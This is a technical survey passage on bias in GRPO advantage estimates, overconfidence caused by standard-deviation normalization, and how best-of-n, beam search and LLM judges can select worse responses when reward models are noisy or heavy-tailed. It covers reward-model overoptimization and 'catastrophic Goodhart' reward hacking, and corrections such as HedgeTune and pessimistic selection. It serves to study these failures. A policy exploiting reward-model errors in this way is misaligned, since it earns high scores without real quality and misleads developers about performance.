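In mixed groups, wrong answers get a penalty 68% larger than they should. But 48% of wrong answers are in all-wrong groups, where they get no penalty. These errors offset each other so that, over all groups, right and wrong answers both end up with 7/8 of their true advantage. The expected update therefore points in the same direction as the true gradient and is 7/8 as large. Discarding unanimous groups doesn't change this total because they contributed nothing to it.

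Yang and colleagues state that the baseline is unbiased over all groups, but they argue that its conditional bias in mixed groups makes a model learn too little from hard prompts. That conclusion doesn't follow for this kind of update, because the estimate bias causes no outcome bias.

Refilling the batch with fresh prompts doesn't change the direction of the average update either. If the trainer draws 1,000 groups for prompts with p = 0.1 and 1,000 for prompts with p = 0.5, about 570 of the first kind and 992 of the second are mixed. The hard prompts are underrepresented in the batch, but their mixed groups have proportionally larger updates on average, because the same total comes from fewer groups. Averaging over a full batch of mixed groups multiplies the contributions of both kinds by the same number. On this analysis, dynamic sampling helps by making updates larger and less noisy, without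 correcting their direction.

The argument does not fully hold when a trainer reuses a batch for several updates. In that case, *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) finds bias terms proportional to the learning rate, and PPO clipping adds further bias.

The discarded groups must also have a gradient of exactly zero. Suppose a trainer also dropped groups with only one right answer out of eight. A prompt with p = 0.1 would lose 53% of its expected update and one with p = 0.5 would lose less than 2%, so training would underweight hard prompts. With graded rewards, dropping groups whose scores are close but not identical causes the same problem, because those groups still have a gradient.

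### Leaving a response out of its own baseline

The factor (G − 1)/G appears because a right answer raises the baseline it is compared with and a wrong answer lowers it, not because groups are dropped. It accounts for almost all of the shortfall that Yang and colleagues report for right answers to hard prompts, such as the 0.788 instead of 0.9 in the table.

The RLOO algorithm removes this factor with a leave-one-out baseline, which compares each response with the average of the others. In a group with two right answers out of eight, a right answer then gets an advantage of 1 − 1/7 = 0.857 instead of 0.75, and a wrong one gets −2/7 = −0.286 instead of −0.25. Bay and Yearick prove that the ordinary advantage is (G − 1)/G times the leave-one-out advantage in every group, not only on average.

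If all groups are the same size, the correction is equivalent to a slightly higher learning rate. It matters more when group sizes vary, because without it a prompt with four responses gets 75% of its true gradient and one with sixteen gets 94%. A system that samples more responses for some prompts therefore also gives those prompts more weight.

*CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changes the baseline for a different reason. With graded rewards, a wrong answer can score above its group's average if the other answers are worse, and GRPO then reinforces it. CoRPO prevents this by keeping the baseline at or above a fixed score that marks an acceptable answer. This floor biases the update because a response's own reward can determine whether the floor applies, but the bias is deliberate. Models trained on coding with CoRPO did better on mathematics than those trained on coding with GRPO,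 and models trained on mathematics with CoRPO likewise did better on coding.

### What changes the weight of a prompt

Two common variations do change the expected update. One is to resample the same prompt until it produces a mixed group, instead of moving on to another prompt. The hard prompt then appears as often as the medium one, but its mixed groups still carry the larger average update, which is no longer offset by the prompt appearing less often. Its weight is therefore divided by its chance of producing a mixed group.

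The other is GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which for right-or-wrong rewards is √(k(G − k))/G. The standard deviation is largest when the group splits evenly and smallest when only one answer differs from the rest, so dividing by it strengthens the updates from lopsided groups.

The table below shows how much weight each rule gives to raising a prompt's success rate by a given amount, with G = 8. The weights are scaled so that a prompt solved half the time has a weight of 1.

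| Success rate | Mean-centered, refilled with fresh prompts | Divided by the standard deviation | Same prompt resampled until mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 1.41 | 12.8 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.74 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.74 |

*DAPO* refills the batch with fresh prompts but still divides by the standard deviation, so it weights prompts as the middle rule does. As groups get larger, the weight from this division approaches 1/√(p(1 − p)), which would raise the figure for a success rate of 0.01 from 1.41 to about 5. Small groups limit the effect because they rarely contain both right and wrong answers when the prompt is very hard.

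Bay and Yearick tested this in a simulation with 6,000 prompts whose difficulties came from Big-Math. With groups of eight, prompts with success rates below 0.1 or above 0.9 received 17.0% of the total gradient with the division and 14.3% without it. The quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start reached an average success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. Part of that difference may be due to larger steps, since the division at least doubles every update.

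Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, describe these weights as different objectives. Training without the division maximizes the average of p, each prompt's success rate, while adding the division changes the objective to the average of arcsin √p when groups are large. Sampling each prompt until it yields a fixed number of right answers, then training on those answers, maximizes the average of log p, which puts great weight on the hardest prompts. A model that solves every prompt is best under all three objectives, and Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer either of the other two to the plain success rate. The division is therefore a bias only if the goal is to maximize the plain success rate, and a developer may want to emphasize hard prompts instead.

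HA-DW also changes how much weight each prompt gets. If C = 0.5 and the advantages are only mean-centered, a prompt with a success rate of 0.1 or 0.9 gets about 1.28 times the weight of one solved half the time. HA-DW's gains may therefore come from this reweighting, although in the experiments it was applied on top of GRPO's own division by the standard deviation.

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends the division as a way to adapt the step to the local curvature of the objective. It compares several alternatives, including dividing by the standard deviation of all the rewards in a batch, which keeps the scale steady without changing the relative weights of prompts in that batch.

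The case for dividing is weaker when the rewards come from a noisy reward model. If eight responses are equally good and their scores differ only by small random errors, the division enlarges those errors until they look like real differences. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved results with such rewards but made little difference with exact right-or-wrong rewards in mathematics. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026), which studies rewards that depend on the other responses in the group, found that the division also changed the policy's probabilities at the end of training, by up to 0.19.

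### Overconfidence about chance outcomes

The clearest harm from the division appears when a model has to predict events that are partly random. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to state the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had given to the actual outcome. On average, this reward is highest when the model states the true probability, so randomness in the outcomes should not bias its predictions.

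The first experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own random rate of positive answers. A minimal model chose among probabilities from 0.01 to 0.99. In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B predicted whether reducing a given gene's activity would strongly affect a cell. The outcomes came from laboratory experiments. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies.

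| Method | Calibration error, artificial data | Calibration error, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

On the artificial data, GRPO pushed every prediction to the highest available probability if the category's true rate was above 0.5 and to the lowest if it was below. Removing the division fixed this in both experiments. Accuracy hardly differed because it depends only on whether a prediction is above or below 0.5, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. In the gene experiments, the researchers evaluated GRPO at the same late step as the other methods, although its validation reward had started to fall much earlier. Stopping sooner might have limited the damage.

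The cause is that all the predictions in a group face the same outcome. Suppose they cluster around a probability c with a small spread d, and the event really happens with probability p. If it happens, the rewards in the group have a spread of about d/c, and if it doesn't, about d/(1 − c). Without the division, the average push toward higher predictions is

p/c − (1 − p)/(1 − c),

which is zero when c equals p. Dividing each group's rewards by their spread turns the push into

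(p − (1 − p))/d = (2p − 1)/d.

The formula no longer contains the current prediction c. Each outcome now moves the prediction by the same amount, however surprising it was, so the prediction always moves toward the more frequent outcome. If an event has a true probability of 0.7, a model that already predicts 0.9 should lower its prediction, but the divided advantages raise it further.

Bereket and Leskovec calculated a similar bias for a reward based on the squared error of the prediction, though they did not train models with it. They also checked whether PPO clipping contributed. On the artificial data, GRPO's calibration error was 0.239 both with one update per batch, where clipping has no effect, and with ten updates, even when the clipping range was only 0.001.

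## Best-of-n: when the winner is overrated and when it is worse

Developers also select responses by score after training. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. A developer can try to get better answers by increasing n, without changing the model.

Selecting the highest of several noisy reward model scores makes the winning score too high on average. Users never see that score, so this bias mainly affects developers who use it to judge the system. A larger n can also make the response itself worse, depending on what kind of errors the reward model makes.

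### Equal, normally distributed noise

In the earlier example, true quality and normal noise both had a standard deviation of 1. Going from 10 responses to 1,000 raises the winner's average score from 2.18 to 4.58 above the mean, and its average true quality from 1.09 to 2.29 above the mean. The winner is better, even though its score overstates its quality by about twice as much.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use this case as a baseline in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. In the baseline, a fixed share of any lead in score, the reliability λ, reflects a real lead in quality, so true quality cannot fall as the winning score rises. If it does fall, the reward model must have some other kind of error.

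Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give a more general condition. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of responses at score percentile u, which runs from 0 for the lowest scores to 1 for the highest. The winner's average true quality is then

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) × n × u^(n−1) du.

The weight n × u^(n−1) moves toward the highest scores as n grows. With 64 responses, the winner comes from the top 1% of the score distribution 47% of the time. A larger n can therefore lower true quality only if Q falls somewhere, meaning that responses with higher scores are worse on average than some with lower scores. The paper proves that Q never falls if the noise is independent of quality and the logarithm of its density is concave, as it is for the normal distribution.

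### When bad responses have noisier scores

Suppose half of the responses are good, with a true quality of 1, and half are bad, with a true quality of 0. The reward model's score is the true quality plus normal noise that averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for good responses and 1 for bad ones. This model scores a good response above a bad one 81% of the time.

| Responses n | Winner's average score | Winner's average true quality |
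|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.37 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1.86 | 0.67 |
| 64 | 2.27 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 2.66 | 0.27 |
| 1,024 | 3.06 | 0.09 |

The true quality in the table is also the share of winners that are good. The winner among four responses is better on average than a random choice, but the winner among 64 is no better, and the winner among 1,024 is bad 91% of the time. This happens because a score of 3 is three standard deviations above a bad response's true quality but four above a good one's, so bad responses score above 3 about 43 times as often as good ones.

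Gui and colleagues prove the general result for normal noise whose standard deviation σ varies with true reward. As n grows, the winner's true reward tends to the level at which σ is largest. If that level is below average, best-of-n eventually does worse than picking at random. The log-probability of reaching a very high score s is roughly −s²/(2σ²), and true reward affects only a smaller term proportional to s. At extreme enough scores, differences in noise therefore matter more than differences in true reward.

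In their simulations, when the worst responses had the most noise, true quality peaked at an n between 4 and 32 in four of six settings. By n = 512, it had fallen by 0.6 to 1.9 standard deviations of true quality. In the setting that peaked at 32, the reward model still ranked 83% of pairs correctly. When the best responses had the most noise, true quality was highest at n = 512 in all six settings.

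Selection can fail even when the noisiest responses are of average quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example in which a reward model scores very good and very bad responses exactly, but adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 to those within one standard deviation of average quality. The errors average zero at every level of quality, yet almost all extremely high scores belong to near-average responses, so the gain from selection approaches zero as selection gets stronger.

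If the amount of noise is unrelated to quality, the damage is milder. Winners still come increasingly from the noisiest group, but if quality is normally distributed in every group, they keep improving in the long run, at that group's slow rate. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026), a paper on how often to query a judge, assumes that noise variance can differ between responses, but the harmful case also requires the noise to be largest where quality is low.

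### Heavy-tailed errors

An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Very large errors are still rare, but they are common enough to dominate the highest scores.

Suppose half the responses are correct, with a true value of 1, and the others are wrong, with a true value of 0. The table below shows the chance that a response with a given score is correct under three kinds of noise, each with a scale of 1. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom is heavy-tailed.

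| Score | Normal noise | Laplace noise | Student's t noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 73% | 51% |

A wrong response needs an error of 10 to score 10, while a correct one needs an error of 9. Under normal noise, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10, so the response is almost certainly correct. Under Laplace noise, whose tails fall exponentially, the smaller error is 2.7 times as likely however high the score. Under Student's t noise, the smaller error is 1.5 times as likely at a score of 10 and 1.04 times as likely at a score of 100, so an extreme score is almost no evidence that the response is correct.

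As n grows, best-of-n therefore approaches perfect accuracy with normal noise, levels off with Laplace noise, and returns to the average with heavy-tailed noise. Gui and colleagues calculate that the best n for the Student's t example is 11. The best n is 5 with one degree of freedom, where the tail is heavier, and between 22 and 24 with five degrees of freedom.

With 30 degrees of freedom, the error distribution's tail is only slightly heavier than a normal distribution's, and simulated quality was still rising at n = 512, although it must eventually fall. Even a small proportion of heavy-tailed errors brings quality back to the average as n increases. Quality could therefore still fall at larger n even if it rises up to the largest n tested.

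Kwa and colleagues proved a related result for responses that score above a threshold t. The score is the true quality V plus an independent error X. The error must be subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed, which means that when the sum of two errors is very large, one of them almost always accounts for it. True quality must have a sufficiently lighter tail, so that for some p > 1,

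t^p × P(V > t) / P(X > t) → 0 as t → ∞.

The average true quality of responses scoring above t then returns to the overall average as t rises. If the tails are light enough that P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) tends to zero, and true quality has no upper limit, the average instead grows without bound.

The paper is mainly about reinforcement learning with a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model. When scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no divergence by very rarely producing responses with extremely high scores. Its true quality may be no better than the original model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

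They also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normally distributed, as did a smaller Pythia model's scores for random text. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random text were heavy-tailed.

A direct search for text with extreme scores also found no way to raise the reward much at a low KL divergence. If 1% of responses had been the highest-scoring text found, the average reward would have risen by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35, compared with about 10 for best-of-60,000. This is evidence against heavy tails in these models, but samples of this size can miss rare errors, and light-tailed errors are harmless only if they are independent of quality.

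*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) proposes adapting selection to the tail of the scores for each prompt, choosing the top-scoring response when the tail is light and being more cautious when it is heavy. But the shape of the scores alone cannot show whether the highest-scoring responses are good or bad. In tests by Gui and colleagues, a simple measure of the spread of the highest scores predicted harmful selection poorly.

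### The rise and fall of true quality

In a classic experiment, Gao and colleagues measured how score and true quality diverge. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a substitute for true quality. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's preferences and selected responses by the smaller models' scores. As n grew, the smaller models' scores for the winner kept rising, while the large model's score for it first rose and then fell.

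They measured how far selection moves the output away from the original model by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The true gain closely followed

R = d × (α − β × d),

where α and β depend on the reward model. They chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality fell later.

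According to the formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. If quality peaked at n = 100, it would return to its starting level only at about 5 million responses. So when this formula holds, setting n somewhat too high does fairly little harm.

Independent normal noise cannot produce such a fall. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to the reward model's errors on responses unlike its training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the model may continue to reward length where it no longer helps. Kwa and colleagues likewise attribute the fall to errors that depend on true quality. Such an error is already a bias before selection, and selection amplifies it by favoring the responses in which it is largest.

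A small example produces a similar curve. Suppose content and length vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. True quality is content minus the square of the length's distance from average, so very long answers are bad. The reward model measures content perfectly, but it adds half a point for each standard deviation of length and ignores the penalty. The winner's true quality is higher than a random response's by 1.03 with n = 10, by 1.15 with n = 100, and by 0.97 with n = 1,000. With a million responses, it is about 0.2 lower. This happens because the gain from better content grows in proportion to the winning score's lead, while the length penalty grows with the square of that lead.

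Removing one such feature from the score may not be enough. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied models trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. In these models, correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

### How much preference data helps

Gao and colleagues found that more training comparisons improved the results, but they could not find a clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. In their model, responses have normally distributed true quality with standard deviation σ, and the largest possible gain is

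σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. Data limits the gain because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant, and selection cannot do better than finding the best of those. Increasing n beyond that point brings no gain, and may do harm if the reward model is imperfect.

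They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and smaller reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they generated 8,192 responses and looked for the n with the highest true gain. With the smallest reward model, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak gain, compared with 57.1% for a line in M. A line in log M fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, so the exact form remains uncertain.

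Either way, more data has sharply diminishing returns. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500 but raises √(log M) by only 40%. The pattern remained when added random noise changed about a third of the preference labels.

### Where selection failed on checkable answers

Gui and colleagues used public data with correctness labels that do not depend on another reward model. The data contain 32 responses to each prompt, for five tasks covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and instruction-following. They tested 13 reward models on each task, for 65 combinations.

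In six combinations, all involving programming, the top eighth of responses by score had a smaller share of correct answers than the full set. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower at n = 32. With three other reward models, selection lowered accuracy from the start. The winner among 32 was less accurate than a random response by 16.5 points with Starling-7B, 17.1 with InternLM2-7B and 7.6 with Nemotron-340B.

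The six reward models were poor at ranking code in general, ordering between 39% and 54% of program pairs correctly, when guessing would get 50%. Ordinary ranking accuracy therefore predicted the failures almost as well as accuracy among the top scores did. A reward model could still rank well overall and fail at the top, as in the simulation, but that does not explain these results.

The highest-scoring wrong programs looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs, and more often had valid syntax and a written description of the function. The failures also depended on which model wrote the code. Eurus gave its top scores to better-than-average programs when Llama-3-8B wrote them and to worse-than-average ones when Claude 3 Haiku did. Kwa and colleagues had found that scores from the same Starling-7B reward model looked light-tailed on chat responses, so light tails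 in one setting did not guarantee useful selection in another.

The researchers also generated 256 answers to each problem in two mathematics benchmarks and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models were given both question and answer, no decline in accuracy was distinguishable from chance. When Tulu-3 8B was given only the answers to MATH-500 problems, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and then fell by 6 points. Replacing the question with a placeholder, instead of removing it, largely eliminated the drop, so the missing question alone does not explain it. The changed chat format may have contributed.

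### LLM judges

Many developers use a general language model as the judge instead of training a reward model. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2025) analyzes a judge with the wrong target in a regression problem where each answer is a number. The judge scores answers higher the closer they are to that target.

Suppose the sampled answers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The correct answer is 1, but the judge scores answers higher the closer they are to 3, with no random error. A single sample has an average squared error of 2. Choosing the highest-scoring of five samples moves the answer toward 1 and reduces the error to about 0.5. With 100 samples, the chosen answer is usually well above 1, and the error rises above 2.

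Halder and Pehlevan show that more samples keep helping when the target is nearly correct, but that the best number of samples is finite when the target is sufficiently misplaced. Accuracy also peaked at a finite number of samples in an experiment on grade-school mathematics, where Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the answers and Mistral-7B-Instruct scored them. The selection rule in both the theory and the experiment picks answers at random but favors those with higher scores. Ordinary best-of-n is the limiting case in which the rule always picks the highest-scoring answer.

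Judges that do well on pairs can also look much worse when they choose among many candidates. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), which tests judges of research agents, found that judges were less accurate at picking a verified result over four to seven flawed alternatives than over just one. Part of such a drop occurs even if the judge is equally reliable, because each added wrong answer is another chance for a lucky score to win. For example, if the noise in its scores is normal and equal for all answers, a judge that prefers the right answer to a wrong one 80% of the time would pick the right answer over five wrong ones only about 51% of the time.

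### Beam search

Beam search applies selection repeatedly while the model is still writing. With a width of k, the search generates k possible next steps for each of k partial solutions, then keeps the k highest-scoring of the resulting k² candidates. An early scoring error can therefore eliminate the right solution before the model finishes it.

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, analyze one such selection among n candidates. Exactly one is right, its true quality is higher than that of the others by Δ, and every score has independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. The highest score among the n − 1 wrong candidates exceeds their true quality by about σ × √(2 log(n − 1)). This excess reaches Δ when

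n = 1 + e^(Δ²/(2σ²)),

which the paper treats as the largest useful number of candidates. The limit grows exponentially with the squared signal-to-noise ratio, (Δ/σ)². It is about 2.6 candidates when Δ/σ is 1, 8.4 when it is 2, and 91 when it is 3, which correspond to beam widths of 1, 2 and 9. Under this formula, halving the scorer's noise is worth far more than doubling the width.

The experiments used 5,975 questions from ten subjects and compared two scorers. Perplexity favors text to which the model itself assigns high probability, while the process reward model was trained to judge whether each reasoning step is correct. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

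| Model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Process reward model, width 1 | Process reward model, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

Wider search helped all three models with the trained scorer, but helped none of them appreciably with perplexity. The two declines under perplexity are less certain, because the standard errors at width 4 were 3.4 points for Llama and 2.7 for Mistral. Perplexity often barely distinguished the candidates. The two highest scores differed by less than 0.1 in 44% of 2,770 selections on biology questions.

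The formula is a conservative bound, as Dalal and colleagues acknowledge, because it assumes that every additional candidate is wrong. If each new candidate instead has the same chance of being right, and the noise in every score is normal with the same variance, the top-scoring candidate never becomes less likely to be right as n grows. A real decline under perplexity scoring would therefore suggest another kind of error, such as a preference for predictable but wrong steps. Dalal and colleagues did not measure Δ and σ separately or test widths above 4, so their results support the importance of a good scorer but do not test the exponential growth.

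## Corrections for best-of-n selection

A reward model can misrank responses because of random noise, because it scores some responses less reliably than others, or because it rewards the wrong features. Most corrections for best-of-n address only one of these errors, and some correct the reported score without improving the selected response.

### Adjusting the scores

Shrinkage, described earlier, corrects the winner's score. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies it to the measured gain of the best candidate. Shrinkage changes which response is selected only if some scores are more reliable than others, and the change is an improvement only if the noise estimates are right. Scoring each response repeatedly can provide these estimates for a judge whose scores vary between runs, but not for a reward model that returns the same score every time.

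If only the reported score matters, fresh measurements of the winner are enough to correct it. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, using one part of the data for selection and another for reporting brought the bias in the winner's score close to zero, but left less data for each step. When one option was clearly ahead, the uncorrected score often had lower total error than the corrected one.

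*Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* (Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues, 2023) studies how to choose an option when the noise is normal and its size is known for each option. The ideal rule is the Bayesian one described earlier, which picks the option with the highest expected true value given its score, but it requires knowing how true values are distributed. When the noise is normal and equal across options, the ideal choice is the option with the top score. With other kinds of noise, the top score can be the wrong choice even if the noise is equal across options. For example, if true values are −1 or +1 and the noise is −10 or +10, an option that scores 9 must be worth −1, while one that scores −9 must be worth +1.

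A common shortcut is to subtract a penalty of c × σ from each score, where σ is the standard deviation of that score's noise. The paper proves that this rule can do arbitrarily worse than the ideal one, even with the best c for the scores at hand. Picking the top score can also do arbitrarily worse than the ideal rule.

A single value of c works poorly when responses have very different amounts of noise. Suppose true quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If 1,000 responses have noise of σ = 100, their highest score will be around 324, so c must be about 3.24 to keep that response from being selected. But with the same c, a response that scores 4 with σ = 1 drops to 4 − 3.24 = 0.76. Its expected quality is 2, yet it now ranks below an exactly scored response with a quality of 0.8. Shrinkage handles both cases by reducing the 324 to 0.03 and the 4 to 2.

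Azizzadenesheli and colleagues propose a rule that needs only the order of the noise levels. It draws a random fraction, keeps that fraction of the options with the least noise, and picks the one with the highest score. If half of the options have low enough noise, the rule guarantees at least 1/80 of the expected value of the best option. This guarantee is weak, but neither of the simpler rules has a comparable one.

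### Limiting the selection pressure

When the highest scores are misleading, a developer can select less aggressively. Soft best-of-n draws n responses and picks one with probability proportional to e^(b × score). Setting b to zero makes every response equally likely, and a very large b gives ordinary best-of-n.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) introduces a variant of best-of-n called Best-of-Poisson. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many responses. Its only setting is the mean of the Poisson distribution. If scores are uniformly distributed, the resulting policy is almost identical to the one with the highest average score for a given KL divergence from the original model.

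Their algorithm HedgeTune chooses the setting for any of these methods. It needs a sample of responses with both reward-model scores and true rewards, which could come from people or from a stronger judge. HedgeTune converts the scores to percentiles u and estimates Q(u), the average true reward at each percentile. For best-of-n, it then looks for the n at which the true reward stops rising, where

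∫₀¹ Q(u) × (1 + n log u) × u^(n−1) du = 0.

In one test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and altered the scores so that they were misleading only among the top 5%. From about n = 50, soft best-of-n with a tuned b gave about 10% higher true reward than ordinary best-of-n. In a second test, they trained small reward models on preferences from a larger one, in some cases with 25% of the labels wrong. When true reward had a peak, tuning found it. When selecting on the small model's scores always lowered true reward, the best setting was to ignore them.

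HedgeTune relies on a theorem that the true reward has at most one peak or trough as n grows. The theorem is stated for any bounded reward, but it doesn't hold for every Q(u). It does hold if Q(u) changes direction only once. If the only good responses are those between the 50th and 90th percentiles and those in the top 0.1%, the chance of selecting a good response rises to 61% at n = 3, falls to about 5% at n = 45 and rises again to 63% at n = 1,000. Gui and colleagues prove the correct general result, that the best-of-n curve changes direction no more times than Q(u) does. A developer should therefore inspect the whole curve before relying on a single solution of the equation.

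Gui and colleagues also test a more selective correction. They use half of the labeled data to check whether the four highest-scoring of 32 responses are worse than average. They limit n only if those four are worse, and evaluate that limit on the other half. The results are competitive with soft best-of-n.

### Regularization and coverage

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how close any selection rule can come to a better policy. The answer depends on the reward model's root-mean-square error ε on the model's ordinary responses, and on coverage. They measure coverage by C, the average over the better policy's responses of

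probability under the better policy / probability under the current model.

If the better policy is the current model restricted to its correct answers, and one answer in ten is correct, C is 10. No rule can guarantee a shortfall in true reward smaller than about √C × ε/4.

Best-of-n cannot always match this limit. Increasing n yields more good responses, but it can also make a particular overrated response up to n times as likely to be chosen as it would be with a single sample. With the best n, the guaranteed shortfall shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, so cutting the reward model's error by a factor of 1,000 would cut the guaranteed shortfall by a factor of only 100.

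Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the number of responses from the strength of selection. It works as follows:

1. Draw n responses and score them.
2. Find the cut-off at which the average excess above it, counting lower scores as zero, equals a chosen number β.
3. Go through the responses and accept each with probability proportional to its excess, returning the first one accepted.

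For scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and β = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.5, and the top two responses exceed it by 0.3 and 0.1. The highest-scoring response is three times as likely to be selected as the second. With β = 0.3, the cut-off falls to 0.2, and the highest-scoring response is only 1.5 times as likely to be selected as the second. The method matches the theoretical limit up to a constant when β is set correctly, and its guarantee does not worsen as n grows.

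The researchers tested the regularized method with the language model Phi-3-Mini and 8,192 responses per problem. On grade-school math with OASST, a small reward model, ordinary best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single response, while the regularized method raised it by 0.9%. With the larger ARMO-RM, ordinary best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the regularized method by 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant, even though the researchers tuned β but not n, which favored the regularized method.

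### Average reward or win rate

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favorable conclusion about best-of-n by measuring its performance by win rate instead. The win rate is the probability that the selected response is better than an ordinary one, with ties counting as half. They also measure the reward model's error by how often it ranks two responses in the wrong order, since developers usually train reward models on comparisons.

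By this measure, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Sriraman and Block propose a simpler rule than the regularized method of Huang and colleagues: draw many responses and return a random one from the top 1/M. The regularized method can fall short by an arbitrarily larger amount than this rule. As the number of responses grows, the expected quality of the returned response approaches the average quality of that top fraction, so extra responses don't cause reward hacking.

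Selection can achieve a high win rate and still lower the average reward. If it improves a response by 1 point in 95% of cases and makes it 30 points worse in the other 5%, the win rate is 95%, but the average reward falls by 0.55 points. Win rate is a reasonable measure when users choose between ordinary answers, but a poor one when a rare bad response could do serious harm.

The measures agree for right-or-wrong answers, so we can compare the rules directly on them. The table below uses the earlier example, in which good responses have a value of 1 and noise of 0.5, and bad responses have a value of 0 and noise of 1. Except in the rows with a fixed n, it assumes a very large number of responses and the best setting for each rule.

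| Selection rule | Chance of a good response |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% |
| Best-of-1,024 | 9% |
| Best-of-5, the best fixed n | 73% |
| Soft best-of-n, raw scores | 66% |
| Soft best-of-n, score percentiles | 72% |
| InferenceTimePessimism weights | 73% |
| Random choice from the top third | 76% |
| Response with a score closest to 1.33 | 80% |

The last rule does best because a response is most likely to be good when its score is 1.33. Above that, bad responses make up a larger share because their scores are noisier. None of the other rules can rank a score of 1.33 above a score of 3. Finding the best score requires true labels, but so does HedgeTune. A developer who has them may gain more by recalibrating the scores than by tuning n.

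### Adapting to each prompt

Best-of-Tails, the method of Hsu and colleagues, moves between soft best-of-n and linear weights like those of Huang and colleagues. It scales the scores to between 0 and 1 and looks at the K highest, where K is about √n. It then estimates

κ = average of log((1 − r_next) / (1 − r)),

where r is each of the K scores and r_next is the next score below them. The weight of a response is

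(1 + (α − 1) × r/t)^(1/(α − 1)), with α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀),

where t sets the strength of selection and κ₀ is a reference value. A small κ brings α close to 1, which gives soft best-of-n, and a large κ brings it close to 2, which gives linear weights. With t = 0.1, a score of 0.9 gets 55 times the weight of a score of 0.5 under soft best-of-n, but 2.5 times at α = 1.5 and 1.7 times at α = 2.

Hsu and colleagues compared the methods on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with up to 1,024 responses. The performance of ordinary and soft best-of-n typically declined at large n, and the method of Huang and colleagues stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached higher peaks than Huang and colleagues' method and did not decline. It was also more robust on general instructions, where a separate reward model supplied the true reward.

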